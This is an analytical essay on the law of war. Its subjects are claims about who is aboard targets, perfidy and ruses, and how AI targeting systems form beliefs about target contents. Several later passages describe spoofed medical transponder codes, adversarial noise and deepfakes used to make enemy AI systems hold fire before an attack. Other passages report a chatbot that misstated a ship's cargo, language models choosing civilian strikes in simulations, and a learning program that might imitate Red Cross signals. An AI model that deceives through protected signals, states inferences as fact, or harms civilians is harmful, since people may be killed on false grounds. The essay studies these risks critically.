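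A true claim about who is aboard can exempt these vessels from attack, but under the San Remo Manual the ship must also be doing its normal work, submit to inspection, and obey orders to stop or move out of the way. A hospital ship that breaks these conditions, as the Tachibana Maru did, may be attacked only as a last resort, if the enemy has warned it, given it time to comply, and can't divert or capture it.

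The rules for aircraft are similar. Civil airliners, medical aircraft and aircraft with a safe conduct are exempt from attack, although a medical aircraft flying over or near the enemy generally needs an agreement about its route and timing to be safe. Carrying prisoners does not exempt a military transport. An agreement covering the flight would, but Ukraine says nobody had made one for the Il-76.

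### Merchant ships that have become targets

Merchant ships lie between these categories. They start out protected from attack, although the enemy may capture them. They can lose that protection by carrying troops or weapons, sailing in a convoy with warships, or resisting capture. The United States also treats ships that help sustain the enemy's war effort as lawful targets, which may include a tanker full of export oil. During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, both sides attacked such shipping. Under a wider definition, targets will more often have civilians aboard.

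The crew is the easier case. McLaughlin explains that merchant sailors generally share the status of their vessel, and that harm to the civilian crew of a naval auxiliary, a support ship under military control, does not count as incidental harm. The American survey ship Bowditch, for instance, has 24 civilian mariners alongside 27 military personnel. On another view, which McLaughlin associates with Lee (2021), in *The Principle of Proportionality in Maritime Armed Conflict*, the attacker should formally weigh harm to the civilian crew, but the advantage of sinking the auxiliary will nearly always be greater. Both views would therefore permit an attack on a ship with two dozen civilian crew.

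The choice between the two views can matter a great deal for passengers. According to the Newport Manual, it is unsettled how much weight passengers should have when they are on a merchant ship that has become a military objective. The argument for counting them is that they don't help run the ship and may not know what is in the hold. The London Protocol of 1936 also protects them by barring a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting the ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or resists a search. The argument against counting them is that a rule based on the platform should apply consistently to every platform the enemy may lawfully attack.

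Suppose an enemy ferry is carrying forty tanks and two thousand refugees. An attacker who follows the platform logic may sink it without weighing the refugees' lives. An attacker who counts them would need an extraordinary military advantage to justify the attack, and forty tanks would probably not be enough. Until states settle the question, a commander who receives a credible claim about passengers has good reason to count them, because ignoring them risks two thousand deaths on a legal theory that its own supporters describe as unsettled.

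### Prisoners and wounded fighters

Captured and wounded soldiers pose a different problem, because the proportionality rule in Protocol I mentions only civilians. Gillard (2018) notes in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that lawyers generally accept the rule as customary law but disagree about whether the customary version covers all protected persons.

The ICRC thinks that attackers must count wounded soldiers when they weigh incidental harm. In its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, it argues that if the law limits incidental harm to civilians, it must also limit harm to the wounded, whom armies have a specific duty to "respect and protect". Some national practice supports this. Australia's 2006 manual includes non-combatants other than civilians in the principle of proportionality. American targeting doctrine from 2013 defined collateral damage as harm to people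 or objects "that would not be lawful military targets", which covers prisoners of war.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* took the opposite position. The 2015 edition said that wounded, sick or shipwrecked fighters had accepted the risk of death or further injury by being close to the fighting, so an attacker did not have to consider them when judging proportionality. The 2016 edition kept that reasoning but added that attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them.

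Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, defends the 2016 position and thinks the ICRC's position is unworkable (Corn, in *Transatlantic Workshop on International Law and Armed Conflict*). He imagines an enemy force withdrawing after a failed attack, probably to regroup and attack again. Its soldiers are loading their wounded onto combat vehicles that carry no medical markings. These are lawful targets, but under the ICRC's position a commander would have to weigh the harm to the wounded before bombing the vehicles. Corn adds that some of the enemy will be wounded after the first salvo of any battle, so every later shot would need the same calculation.

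But he thinks commanders must still take the wounded into account. If the vehicles are taking them to a field hospital, commanders may be able to wait to attack until the wounded have been unloaded. He bases this duty on the treaty rules on precautions, which mention objects with special protection as well as civilians.

Sari and Tinkler propose a third answer in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*. They find it strange that an army must reduce harm to wounded enemies but need not consider how much harm is too much. They also note that killing someone who is out of the fight is a war crime, and that the definition of the crime makes no explicit exception for incidental deaths. Their "non-civilian proportionality rule" would require an attacker to avoid such harm where possible and to justify any that remains by the military benefit. They derive the rule from the ban on unnecessary destruction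 and the duty to respect and protect, so it does not depend on classifying soldiers as civilians.

These positions lead to different instructions for the officer in the invented case, where one plane carries sixty prisoners and a load of missiles. The ICRC would have the officer weigh sixty deaths against the value of destroying the missiles, which might still favour firing. Sari and Tinkler would have the officer first ask whether the deaths can be avoided. Under Corn's reasoning, the officer would ask only whether it is feasible to wait until the prisoners are off the plane. All three would have the officer hold fire if striking the cargo on the ground an hour later would work just as well. They differ only when waiting would mean losing the chance to destroy the missiles.

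The argument from accepted risk also applies poorly to prisoners. A blindfolded prisoner is on a transport plane because his guards put him there, whereas a soldier wounded in a firefight was there because he was fighting. The American text was about the wounded, sick and shipwrecked. The case for counting prisoners is therefore stronger than the case for counting the wounded in Corn's example, and it does not raise his difficulty about the first salvo.

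It is unclear whether the platform-based rule covers that plane. Kraska applies the rule to military aircraft at sea. He relies on Article 49(3) of Protocol I, which limits the protocol's rules on attacks mainly to fighting that may affect civilians on land. He excludes engagements between ships and aircraft from those rules. That exclusion does not cover a missile battery on land firing at a plane over land, where the wreckage may fall on houses.

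If a tool's estimate of incidental harm has a field for civilians but none for prisoners, its designers have in effect adopted the Pentagon's 2015 position, perhaps without knowing that it is disputed.

### Human shields

Prisoners or civilians are human shields if the enemy put them aboard to stop an attack. Article 51(7) of Protocol I forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to protect military objectives or operations, and the Third Geneva Convention likewise bans using prisoners of war this way. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use either group as shields.

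Under Article 51(8), the enemy's unlawful use of human shields does not release the attacker from any of its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The dispute is over how much the shields count in judging whether civilian harm is excessive. On the plainest reading of paragraph 8, they count as much as any other civilians. The British military manual of 2004 allows an attacker to take the enemy's violation into account in that judgment, and the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein has argued that the test must make allowances when the defender has deliberately raised the number of casualties.

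Those who favour a discount argue that if shields count in full, an army can protect any missile by seating enough people around it, and will do so again. Opponents object that a discount penalises the hostages for what their captors did. There is also no agreed size for the discount, so a commander who applies one can justify almost any number. The text of Article 51(8) fits the full count better. A full count does not make shielded targets immune, because a target's military value can still outweigh the expected harm to the people around it.

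Some lawyers regard voluntary shields, people who choose to stand in front of a target, as taking part in the fighting. The ICRC accepts this only where they physically obstruct an attack, for instance by blocking a road. Neither view applies to prisoners, who cannot meaningfully volunteer in captivity.

Using people to shield a target works only if the attacker knows they are there. A true and timely announcement that prisoners are aboard may therefore be a humane warning or part of a crime, depending partly on what else is in the hold. An officer who suspects a crime still has to consider the prisoners' safety.

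### What the holding side owes the people it moves

The law also puts duties on the side holding the prisoners, which decides how to move them days in advance, while the attacker usually has only minutes to decide. The Third Geneva Convention forbids sending prisoners to places where they may be exposed to the fire of the combat zone. It also requires the holding side to take adequate precautions for their safety during transfers, especially by sea or air, and to list everyone being moved before departure. The convention provides for marking prisoner-of-war camps with the letters PW or PG, visible from the air, but it reserves those letters for camps and has no mark for ships or planes carrying prisoners. A government that wants to protect prisoners in transit therefore has to tell the other side about the transport or use a vessel that is exempt from attack.

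Japan did neither during the Second World War when it moved Allied prisoners in the holds of requisitioned merchant ships. It had signed but not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, although it told the Allies it would apply the rules with any necessary changes. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Japanese “Hell Ships” of World War II*, 134 such ships made more than 156 voyages with an estimated 126,000 Allied prisoners. About 1,540 died from conditions in the holds or violence aboard, and more than 19,000 died from Allied attacks on the ships.

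In July 1942, the American submarine Sturgeon sank the Montevideo Maru, which was carrying more than 1,000 captured Australian troops and 200 administrative staff. In September 1944, a British submarine sank the Junyo Maru, and 1,520 prisoners and 4,120 Javanese labourers died. Nothing on the outside of either ship showed who was aboard, so both looked like ordinary enemy cargo ships to the submarine crews.

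But the Allies may have had information that prisoners were aboard. Commanders of the Japanese ships radioed headquarters twice a day, and their messages would have included the number of prisoners. Allied codebreakers were reading this traffic, and from September 1943 a joint centre turned it into intelligence for the Pacific fleet. Theater commanders then decided what to pass on to submarines and warships, which received the ship's name, position, destination, approximate size and defences. Someone had removed the details about prisoners along the way, and there is no evidence that commanders at sea knew prisoners were aboard.

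Knowing which ships held prisoners might not have saved everyone. The ships also carried cargo that Japan needed for the war, and cutting the messages short helped to hide that the Allies had broken the codes. But a submarine captain who knew which ship held the prisoners could sometimes have attacked another one in the same convoy, and an attacker gives up very little by doing so.

The Oryoku Maru combined nearly all these problems. A former liner, she left Manila on 13 December 1944 with at least 1,600 Allied prisoners below and as many as 2,000 Japanese civilians higher up. Planes from two American carriers bombed her for two days. More than a thousand prisoners got into the water, where the Japanese recaptured them. After further voyages and another sinking, American authorities found 128 of the original group in Korea at the end of the war. Japanese gunners were firing from the ship,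 which supports treating her as a military objective. Lawyers today would still disagree about whether to count the civilians and whether to count the prisoners. Neither question came up in 1944, because the pilots had received no claim about either group.

### When a true claim makes a difference

The table shows whether a claim about who is aboard can change the lawfulness of an attack if the claim is true and reaches the attacker in time.

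| Target | Soldiers able to fight | Civilians | Prisoners or wounded fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship or naval auxiliary | No, unless the ship surrenders | No, under the platform-based rule; on a minority view, civilian crew count but rarely tip the balance | No, under the platform-based rule |
| Merchant ship that has become a military objective | No | Unsettled for passengers; most lawyers leave out the crew | Unsettled |
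| Military transport plane | No | Probably yes over land; no over the sea, according to Kraska | Disputed, but precautions such as waiting may be due |
| Military lorry or train | No | Yes, through proportionality and precautions | Disputed, but precautions such as waiting may be due |
| Hospital ship, or cartel ship under an agreement | Yes, because carrying troops can end the exemption | The ship is already exempt | Yes, and decisive while the ship keeps to its conditions |

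## Which deceptions are lawful, and whether a machine can be their victim

Armies may lie to each other about most things. Protocol I permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting trust in legal protection and then betraying it. Many false claims about who is aboard a target are neither. They exploit the enemy's respect for the law, as perfidy does, but the ban does not cover them because they do not directly kill, injure or capture anyone.

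### The elements of perfidy

According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an online legal reference, a deception is banned as perfidy only if it meets four conditions. The deceiver must claim a protection granted by the law of war, not merely appeal to decency. The claim must invite the enemy to believe in that protection, and the deceiver must intend to betray that belief. The betrayal must also kill or injure an enemy or, on a wider view, lead to an enemy's capture. The ban does not cover tricks that only destroy property.

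Article 37 of the protocol gives examples of perfidy: pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded or sick, pretending to be a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

The United States and Israel, which are not parties to Protocol I, dispute how far the harm requirement extends. The American military manual does not count capture as a qualifying harm, and neither does the statute of the International Criminal Court, as the Case Matrix Network points out. If soldiers land in a plane falsely marked as a medical flight and take a radar crew prisoner without killing or injuring anyone, they commit perfidy under Protocol I but not on the American reading.

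Experts also disagree about whether a failed attack counts as perfidy. The ICRC's commentary counts it. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020), an article by a US Marine Corps lawyer, reports that the Tallinn Manual 2.0's experts were split. The manual is a restatement of the law on cyber operations.

Article 38 separately bans the misuse of protective emblems, whether or not anyone is harmed. Price shows the difference with a flag of truce. Soldiers who walk up under the flag and then open fire commit perfidy. If a commander sends soldiers forward under the flag only to delay the enemy, the perfidy rule does not apply, because the trick hurts nobody, but the commander still breaks the law by misusing the flag.

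### Four deceptions

An inflatable tank is a lawful ruse because it imitates military equipment, which the law does not protect from attack. A missile fired at it may still hit a nearby house, and normally the side that fired is responsible for checking the target. But Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that responsibility can shift when one side tampers with what the other side's AI weapon perceives. In Kwik's view, a deceiver who can foresee that the weapon will hit civilians takes on an attacker's duties, including proportionality, because even a careful user often cannot detect such tampering before the weapon fires.

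A false announcement that prisoners are aboard a cargo plane is harder to classify. The protocol lists misinformation as a ruse, but its definition of a ruse excludes tricks that invite trust in legal protection, and this announcement arguably does that. An officer who holds fire because of it does so at least partly because the law protects prisoners. If the plane then lands and its crew unloads missiles, nobody has died through trusting the announcement, so the fourth condition is not met.

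The missiles may kill people a week later. The Tallinn Manual says the perfidious act must be the proximate cause of the death, but delay alone does not rule this out. In one example, a unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a set place some days later, then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept. This is perfidy even if the ambushed soldiers never heard of the email, because the false offer brought them there. The missiles, by contrast, kill people who did not rely on the announcement, and only after a separate decision to launch. If the plane were carrying commandos who attacked the battery that had let it pass, the announcement would be much closer to perfidy.

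The false announcement does not seem to be a use of human shields, because no one is actually being used as a shield. Kwik considers a similar case, in which one side spreads a rumour that civilians are living beside an arms depot when no one lives there. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, since the rule exists to keep real people out of danger, though Kwik accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

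So a press release that lies about prisoners may break no specific rule on deception. Price notes that scholars call such deception "permissible perfidy". *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the law here fails at its purpose of stopping people from eroding its protections by invoking them in bad faith. That criticism is fair, because such lies endanger real prisoners later.

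The answer changes if the deceiver does more than issue a statement. A plane that broadcasts a medical aircraft's identification signal breaks Article 38. The San Remo Manual bars warships from ever posing as hospital ships, passenger ships carrying civilians, or cartel ships, whether or not they attack anyone.

A false medical marking on a plane that only moves supplies is therefore unlawful, but it is not prohibited perfidy, because the crew invites and betrays trust in a legal protection without killing, injuring or capturing anyone. Kwik calls a betrayal that brings only a military benefit "simple perfidy". The Tachibana Maru, which carried troops and ammunition under her red crosses, is the clearest example in the cases above. Protocol I also forbids using medical aircraft to gain a military advantage, and the only weapons they may carry are light ones for the crew's defence and those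 taken from their patients.

If the crew uses the same marking to get close and then opens fire, the attack meets all four conditions once it kills or wounds someone on the other side. It is then perfidy as well as misuse of an emblem, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law classes perfidious use of the red cross as a war crime. If the attack only destroys an empty radar station, it is misuse of the emblem but not perfidy.

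### A plane painted to look civilian

On 2 September 2025, an American aircraft attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The strikes killed 11 people, including two who had survived the first strike. According to ABC News' *Painted plane used in 1st military strike in Caribbean* (2026), the aircraft came from a fleet painted to look civilian and normally reserved for surveillance. Its transponder was broadcasting a military tail number.

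Just Security considers the strikes unlawful because there was no armed conflict, which also means the rule on perfidy did not apply. It concludes that the attack would probably not have been perfidy even in a war, because perfidy requires a specific intent to deceive for military advantage, and the Americans had little to gain by fooling the crew of a boat that could neither escape nor shoot back. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), on the Duke University blog Lawfire, is far more sympathetic to the military but agrees about perfidy. It stresses the transponder and an earlier New York Times report that the people aboard had spotted a military aircraft and turned round.

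The Times report is the better evidence. The people on the boat probably could not have received the transponder signal, but if they had already recognised the plane as military, its paint had not led them to trust it. If they had been fooled, the question of intent would have been much harder.

Just Security adds a more doubtful argument, that the ban may not cover an attack aimed at an object, such as a boat full of drugs, even when the people aboard are almost certain to die. Most attacks in modern war are aimed at vehicles, ships or batteries. If that reading were right, a force could use a false ambulance to approach a tank, destroy it and kill its crew, then argue that the ban did not apply because the tank was the target.

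The plane was painted as a civilian aircraft, but its transponder identified it as military. An image classifier might have labelled it civilian and a radio receiver military. The mismatch did not matter to the people in the boat, who could only see the plane, but it could matter a great deal when software, rather than people, reads the signals on the other side.

### When software is the one that holds fire

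The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with a hypothetical convoy on a contested road at dusk. An AI surveillance system classifies it as medical. The vehicles are broadcasting humanitarian transponder codes, they move as an evacuation would, and their digital signatures match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification. Minutes later the vehicles, which carry no people, release armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

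If a human officer had looked at the codes and held fire, this would plainly be perfidy. In the scenario, nobody looked.

The objection is that Article 37 refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading "him to believe" something, and software has neither confidence nor beliefs. Price puts this case best, using an example from the Tallinn Manual in which an enemy stops the pacemakers of senior officials with malware disguised as a manufacturer's update. Most of the manual's experts thought this was perfidy, but a minority thought that confidence requires a human being, and Price sides with them. The pacemakers accepted the update because it met the conditions in their programs, not because they judged the sender to be a civilian.

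Price also doubts that a wider rule would serve the purpose of the ban, which is to preserve some trust between enemies so that they can surrender, negotiate and spare civilians. An army may lawfully use passwords stolen from its enemy, because armies are expected to guard their passwords, and Price thinks they should guard their software in the same way.

But Price admits that this position has an awkward result. The killing is perfidy if the patient taps "accept" on a phone, but not if the pacemaker accepts the update by itself. Nor is it perfidy if the malware first switches off the request for permission, even though the attacker has then taken away the victim's only chance to refuse.

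Kwik and Velenczei, who devised the convoy scenario with White, had earlier leaned towards Price's view. Kwik preferred the view that machines cannot be fooled, because they only execute their programming. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, thought that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense was "highly limited, if not impossible". In their joint article with White, they now argue that induced restraint is what matters. If a false signal of protection makes the system hold fire, as the law would require for a real medical convoy, the system has relied on the signal in the relevant sense. The intent to betray belongs to the people who designed or sent the convoy, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can intend anything.

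That reply works for the convoy. A pacemaker accepts updates for reasons unrelated to the law of war, whereas a targeting system has a "medical" category because the law protects medical transports. Somebody set the system to hold fire on anything in that category, and so trusted the transponder codes in advance on behalf of everyone the system was defending. Price could answer that nobody trusted this particular convoy, but the soldiers in the Tallinn Manual's ambush had not trusted the email either.

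The reply is weaker in a criminal court. The ICC's definition of the crime refers to the "confidence or belief of one or more persons", and its statute requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly. A state might therefore break Protocol I with a convoy like this, and the officer who sent it might still escape conviction for perfidy.

The problem is often smaller for AI decision-support systems. If an operator cancels a strike because the target is labeled "medical" on a screen, a person has been deceived, and the ordinary rule applies. The dispute matters when the software acts alone, as a Patriot battery can in automatic mode, or when it removes supposedly protected vehicles from the display before an operator sees them.

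### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei think that leaving such deceptions outside the ban would create a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protective signals, the easier those systems are to exploit. If the exploitation is lawful, an army has a reason to build software that gives less weight to those signals, including the ones that protect ambulances.

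Price described the same danger in 2020. He imagined soldiers wearing stickers that a machine would read as a red cross but a person would not notice. Armies might then give up systems that were better than people at sparing civilians, or loosen the systems' standards. But he proposed a different remedy, which was to leave the perfidy rule unchanged and extend the emblem rule to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine.

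Soldiers face a version of this paradox whenever they respect a white flag. Software makes it worse because it behaves consistently, so an enemy can probe one system until a trick works and then use it against every copy. A legal ban cannot remove that weakness, but it can allow those who exploit it to be punished if someone can prove who did it and why. White, Kwik and Velenczei concede that an accused state could blame the deception on an unforeseen result of its own system's learning.

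That excuse is weaker under the emblem rule. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, describes a cyber-defence program that learns by trial and error to reduce attacks on its network. The program might learn that enemies rarely attack systems that appear to belong to the Red Cross, and start imitating one. Kwik and Wiese think this would break the emblem rule even if no operator intended or foresaw it, and even if it fooled only another machine.

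For false claims about what a vehicle is carrying, the emblem rule may therefore do more good than a wider rule on perfidy. If a convoy uses false medical codes to bring up ammunition and never attacks, the trick is not prohibited perfidy, even if it makes the enemy hold back, because it has killed nobody. Yet it gives the other side just as much reason to distrust medical codes. However, lawyers disagree about which digital signs the emblem rule covers. The Tallinn Manual's experts, for example, could not agree whether an email from a false Red Cross address misused the emblem.

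### Noise that no person would recognise

The convoy in the scenario copies signals that real ambulances use. White, Kwik and Velenczei also consider a convoy that broadcasts apparently random noise, which the enemy's software classifies as a medical convoy. They argue that an attacker who designs the noise to produce that label, and then exploits the enemy's restraint, commits much the same wrong as one who flies a false emblem. The next section explains how such inputs work.

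Their argument is weaker here. The ban protects signals that both sides understand, and no ambulance identifies itself with this noise. If an enemy copies real medical codes, an army can protect itself only by trusting those codes less, which endangers real ambulances. But it can try to make its software ignore the noise, and if that works, real ambulances are no worse off. The noise is more like a stolen password than a false red cross. Still, an army that cannot fix the fault may trust the "medical" label less overall, which would endanger real patients.

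Intent also becomes harder to establish. Kwik separates tricks meant to make a system output a protected label, such as "civilian", from tricks meant only to stop it from outputting "soldier". An army that prints a pattern on its uniforms to hide its troops from cameras is using camouflage, even if the enemy's software happens to label the troops as Red Cross staff, which the army may never learn.

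The case for perfidy is therefore strong when an attacker copies a real protective signal, and reasonable when an attacker knowingly designs noise to make a system apply a protected label, then uses the resulting restraint to kill someone. It fails when the noise was meant only to hide something. Telling these cases apart would require the attacker's design records or the targeted system's logs, and each side would probably keep its own records secret.

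### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic false video, image or recording made with AI. The same tests apply to deepfakes as to older forgeries. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (2025) gives the example of a fake video of a unit surrendering. If the enemy stops firing because of the video and the unit then attacks, the video could be part of a perfidious attack. A fake call for a medical evacuation could be used in the same way.

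The article goes too far in saying that a faked commander's order that sends troops into a trap would also meet the criteria. Such an order involves no claim to legal protection, and faking one is closer to using the enemy's passwords, which the law allows. Altered satellite images may or may not meet the criteria. Making a missile store look like a hospital involves a false claim to protection, while showing troops where there are none is a ruse. Making a block of flats look like a barracks may get civilians killed, and on Kwik's reasoning the forger could then share the duties of an attacker.

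A faked video of prisoners boarding a cargo plane has the same legal status as the false press release. It is more convincing, but it does not kill, injure or capture anyone if the plane only delivers its missiles and leaves.

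## How a system builds its account of what a target contains

A faked video of prisoners boarding a cargo plane has no effect until a person or software compares it with what the attacker already believes about the plane. In the hypothetical case, the officer's screen showed "probable missile delivery" before the enemy ministry had posted anything about prisoners. Nobody had looked into the hold, and the label came from a chain of steps, most of which added something no one had seen.

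### From a radar echo to a recommendation

A radar measures an object's position, speed and echo strength. The system can safely infer that the object is a large military transport, because few other aircraft fly like that and the track began at a military airfield. A satellite camera records light and dark patches, here long rectangles beside a runway. An intercepted radio call yields a few words and a rough location for the transmitter.

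Nearly all of the system's evidence concerns the outside of the target. A loaded ship sits lower in the water, so an observer can estimate how much cargo it has, but grain and artillery shells of equal weight push the hull down equally far. The best evidence about contents usually comes from watching the loading, as when a drone happens to be overhead while sixty people walk up the ramp, or from a crew that mentions its cargo on the radio. Without such evidence, the attacker guesses the contents from the type of vehicle, its route, its markings and reports about it.

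Detection software then marks the parts of an image that may deserve attention. Its developers trained it on military equipment, so it may mark the crates but not the bus that brought the prisoners, which is parked beside the hangar. People further along the chain mostly look at what the software has marked, so an unmarked bus drops out of the analysis even though nobody has decided that it doesn't matter.

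Next, a classifier assigns each marked object to a category and gives a score, say 0.9 for "missile container". Many classifiers divide a total of 1 among a fixed list of categories. If the list consists of missile containers, fuel drums and general cargo, the classifier cannot output "prisoners", even if prisoners are aboard. A score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such crates hold missiles only if somebody has tested the scores against crates whose contents they knew. A crate of the right shape can still be empty, and decoys and altered images can push the score further from the truth.

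The software must also connect the crates to the plane. Suppose the classifier is right that the crates have a 0.9 probability of holding missiles, the chance that the crew loaded them onto this plane and not the one parked next to it is 0.8, and the chance that the radar track belongs to this plane is 0.9. If the three are independent, the probability that the battery is aiming at a plane with those missiles aboard is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. An officer who sees only the classifier's 0.9 will be too confident. Even if the missiles were certain to be aboard, the prisoners might be too, since a hold may have room for both.

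The system next checks the target against databases. A target database describes places and equipment that an armed force may want to attack, while a no-strike list names places that it must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. A match means that the target's location or type fits an entry somebody once recorded. If a site is missing from the no-strike list, that means only that nobody added it. These lists work best for buildings. A plane that carries prisoners for one morning will be on a list only if somebody adds the flight in time.

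Written intelligence covers agents' reports, intercepted conversations, captured papers and press articles. These documents record what someone said or wrote. Whether it is true is a further inference, which depends on how that person came to know it. A language model may then condense forty such documents into a paragraph, which the officer will usually read instead of the documents.

Nomination, the step that puts the plane on the list of proposed targets, adds a judgement of how valuable the plane would be to destroy. It adds no information about what is in the hold, although a place at the top of the list can easily look like extra certainty. The officer who reviews the nomination normally sees the same map, image, score and summary, so the review adds judgement but no new information unless the officer opens the original reports or has the plane observed again.

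### How a rumour becomes a confirmed report

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and who passed it on. It can get lost at almost any step in a chain like this one, usually because someone is trying to be brief.

Suppose a mechanic at the enemy airfield tells a contact that, according to a friend, missiles might be flown out this week. The contact's report includes the friend and the "might", but a summary shortens it to "missile shipments expected from the airfield". An analyst updating the database reads the summary and enters the airfield's function as "missile transfer". When new satellite images show crates there, another analyst looks up the airfield and labels them missile containers. The next summary lists the contact, the database entry and the image analysis as three sources confirming the shipment, although all three depend on what the mechanic's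 friend said. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it is much older than AI.

A record can lose its date in the same way. One that lists a building as a barracks may not show whether someone last checked the building in March or twelve years ago.

The ministry's announcement about prisoners can go through the same process. Six news sites copy the post, a tool that collects public information finds seven pages, and the summary mentions "multiple reports" of prisoners aboard. If the announcement is a lie, the officer now has a stronger reason to believe it. If it is true, a summariser might instead drop it as enemy propaganda, or leave it out because the post doesn't give the plane's tail number.

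To avoid both outcomes, the screen would have to show the origin and date of every statement and indicate that seven pages come from one source. That takes space and reading time, which is why people shorten things.

In 2026, the US military made two serious mistakes about what a target contained, one of each kind, and there is no sign in either case that an enemy was trying to deceive it.

### The report about a Chinese ship

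In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated in the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed the episode in September. CNN had four anonymous sources and the Pentagon did not answer its questions, so almost everything the public knows about the case comes from those four people.

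*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an article on the shipping news site gCaptain, summarizes CNN's account of the error. According to that account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot a question using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The chatbot drew on public sources and secret intercepts, and its answer got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out.

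Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation before anyone reached the ship, which continued its voyage. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with finding the error. This is probably a mistake, since according to the other accounts that analyst wrote the report.

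It is less clear what went wrong inside the chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the answer a hallucination, meaning that the software made it up. The published facts also fit the possibility that the intelligence mentioned nuclear components somewhere and the chatbot attached them to the wrong ship. The two faults need different remedies. If a tool has to link every statement to a document, an invented cargo will stand out because it has none. A wrong match would still have a document to link to, and only a person who opens it will notice that it concerns another ship.

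CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying either. One source called the report "entirely false", so someone may know what was aboard. Officials may instead have found only that nothing in the file supported the claim, which would have been reason enough to stop.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable on an analyst's screen, and a colleague who saw it there would probably have asked where it came from. Once the answer was in the usual format of an intelligence report, nothing showed other readers that software had drawn the inference about the cargo.

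Because a cargo ship is slow, officials had time to go back to the raw material while the boarding teams prepared. They could not have done so with a plane eleven minutes from safety. The plan was to board the ship, not sink it, and a search would have shown what was in the hold, as it did on the Tachibana Maru. But it would also have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war. Even without a boarding, one of CNN's sources said, the episode "almost started a war".

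The Maritime Executive adds that, according to the same sources, similar errors had happened before, and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. Nobody has published a count of these errors, and any count would include only those that someone noticed.

### Language models as readers and writers of intelligence

The analyst was doing roughly what the Pentagon's leadership had asked for. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. US officials told CNN that the work is decentralised, with different parts of the government using different tools under different safety standards.

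*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts under which American defence bodies had already bought or tested AI models. One, from November 2024, placed Anthropic's Claude on a classified network, where its uses include summarising intelligence. Another, from the same month, covered Defense Llama, Scale AI's adaptation of Meta's model for generating courses of action. A third programme, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operations plans and orders. At least one other model besides Claude was involved in the Iran war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government acknowledged using Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes. The government did so while defending one of Musk's data centres in a federal lawsuit.

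Drinkall separates tools that collect and display battlefield data from tools that suggest what to do, and considers the second kind more consequential because they change the options a commander sees. The ship case doesn't fit this division well. The chatbot described a cargo and, as far as anyone has reported, recommended nothing, but aircraft still took off. A description of what a target contains can by itself determine what a commander does, because a commander who reads "nuclear components" hardly needs a recommendation to board the ship.

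Language models can read far more intelligence documents than a small staff could. But asking what a ship is carrying encourages the model to name a cargo, even if the file doesn't show what the cargo is. If the analyst instead asks for every document that mentions the cargo, with its date and source, the model is less likely to make a serious mistake and its answer is easier to check, but the analyst has more to read.

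The models write even, confident prose whatever the quality of their source material. A human analyst who is unsure tends to leave traces, such as an odd phrase or a missing detail. Newer models invent things less often than older ones, as The Maritime Executive notes, but they still make mistakes. Busy readers are less likely to look for mistakes as they become rarer.

#### What a simulated war showed

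Drinkall's study instead tests which targets the models choose. It ran 90 multi-turn crisis simulations set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 playing nations. It measured how often each model attacked civilian objects and how often it attacked dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military. It also measured the average and maximum simulated harm to non-combatants.

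All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average harm score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

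The differences between the models are the most useful result. The absolute numbers are a poor guide to what happens in a real headquarters, and Drinkall does not offer them as one. The models were public, had no military adaptation, and acted as whole governments without staff. All three are now several generations old.

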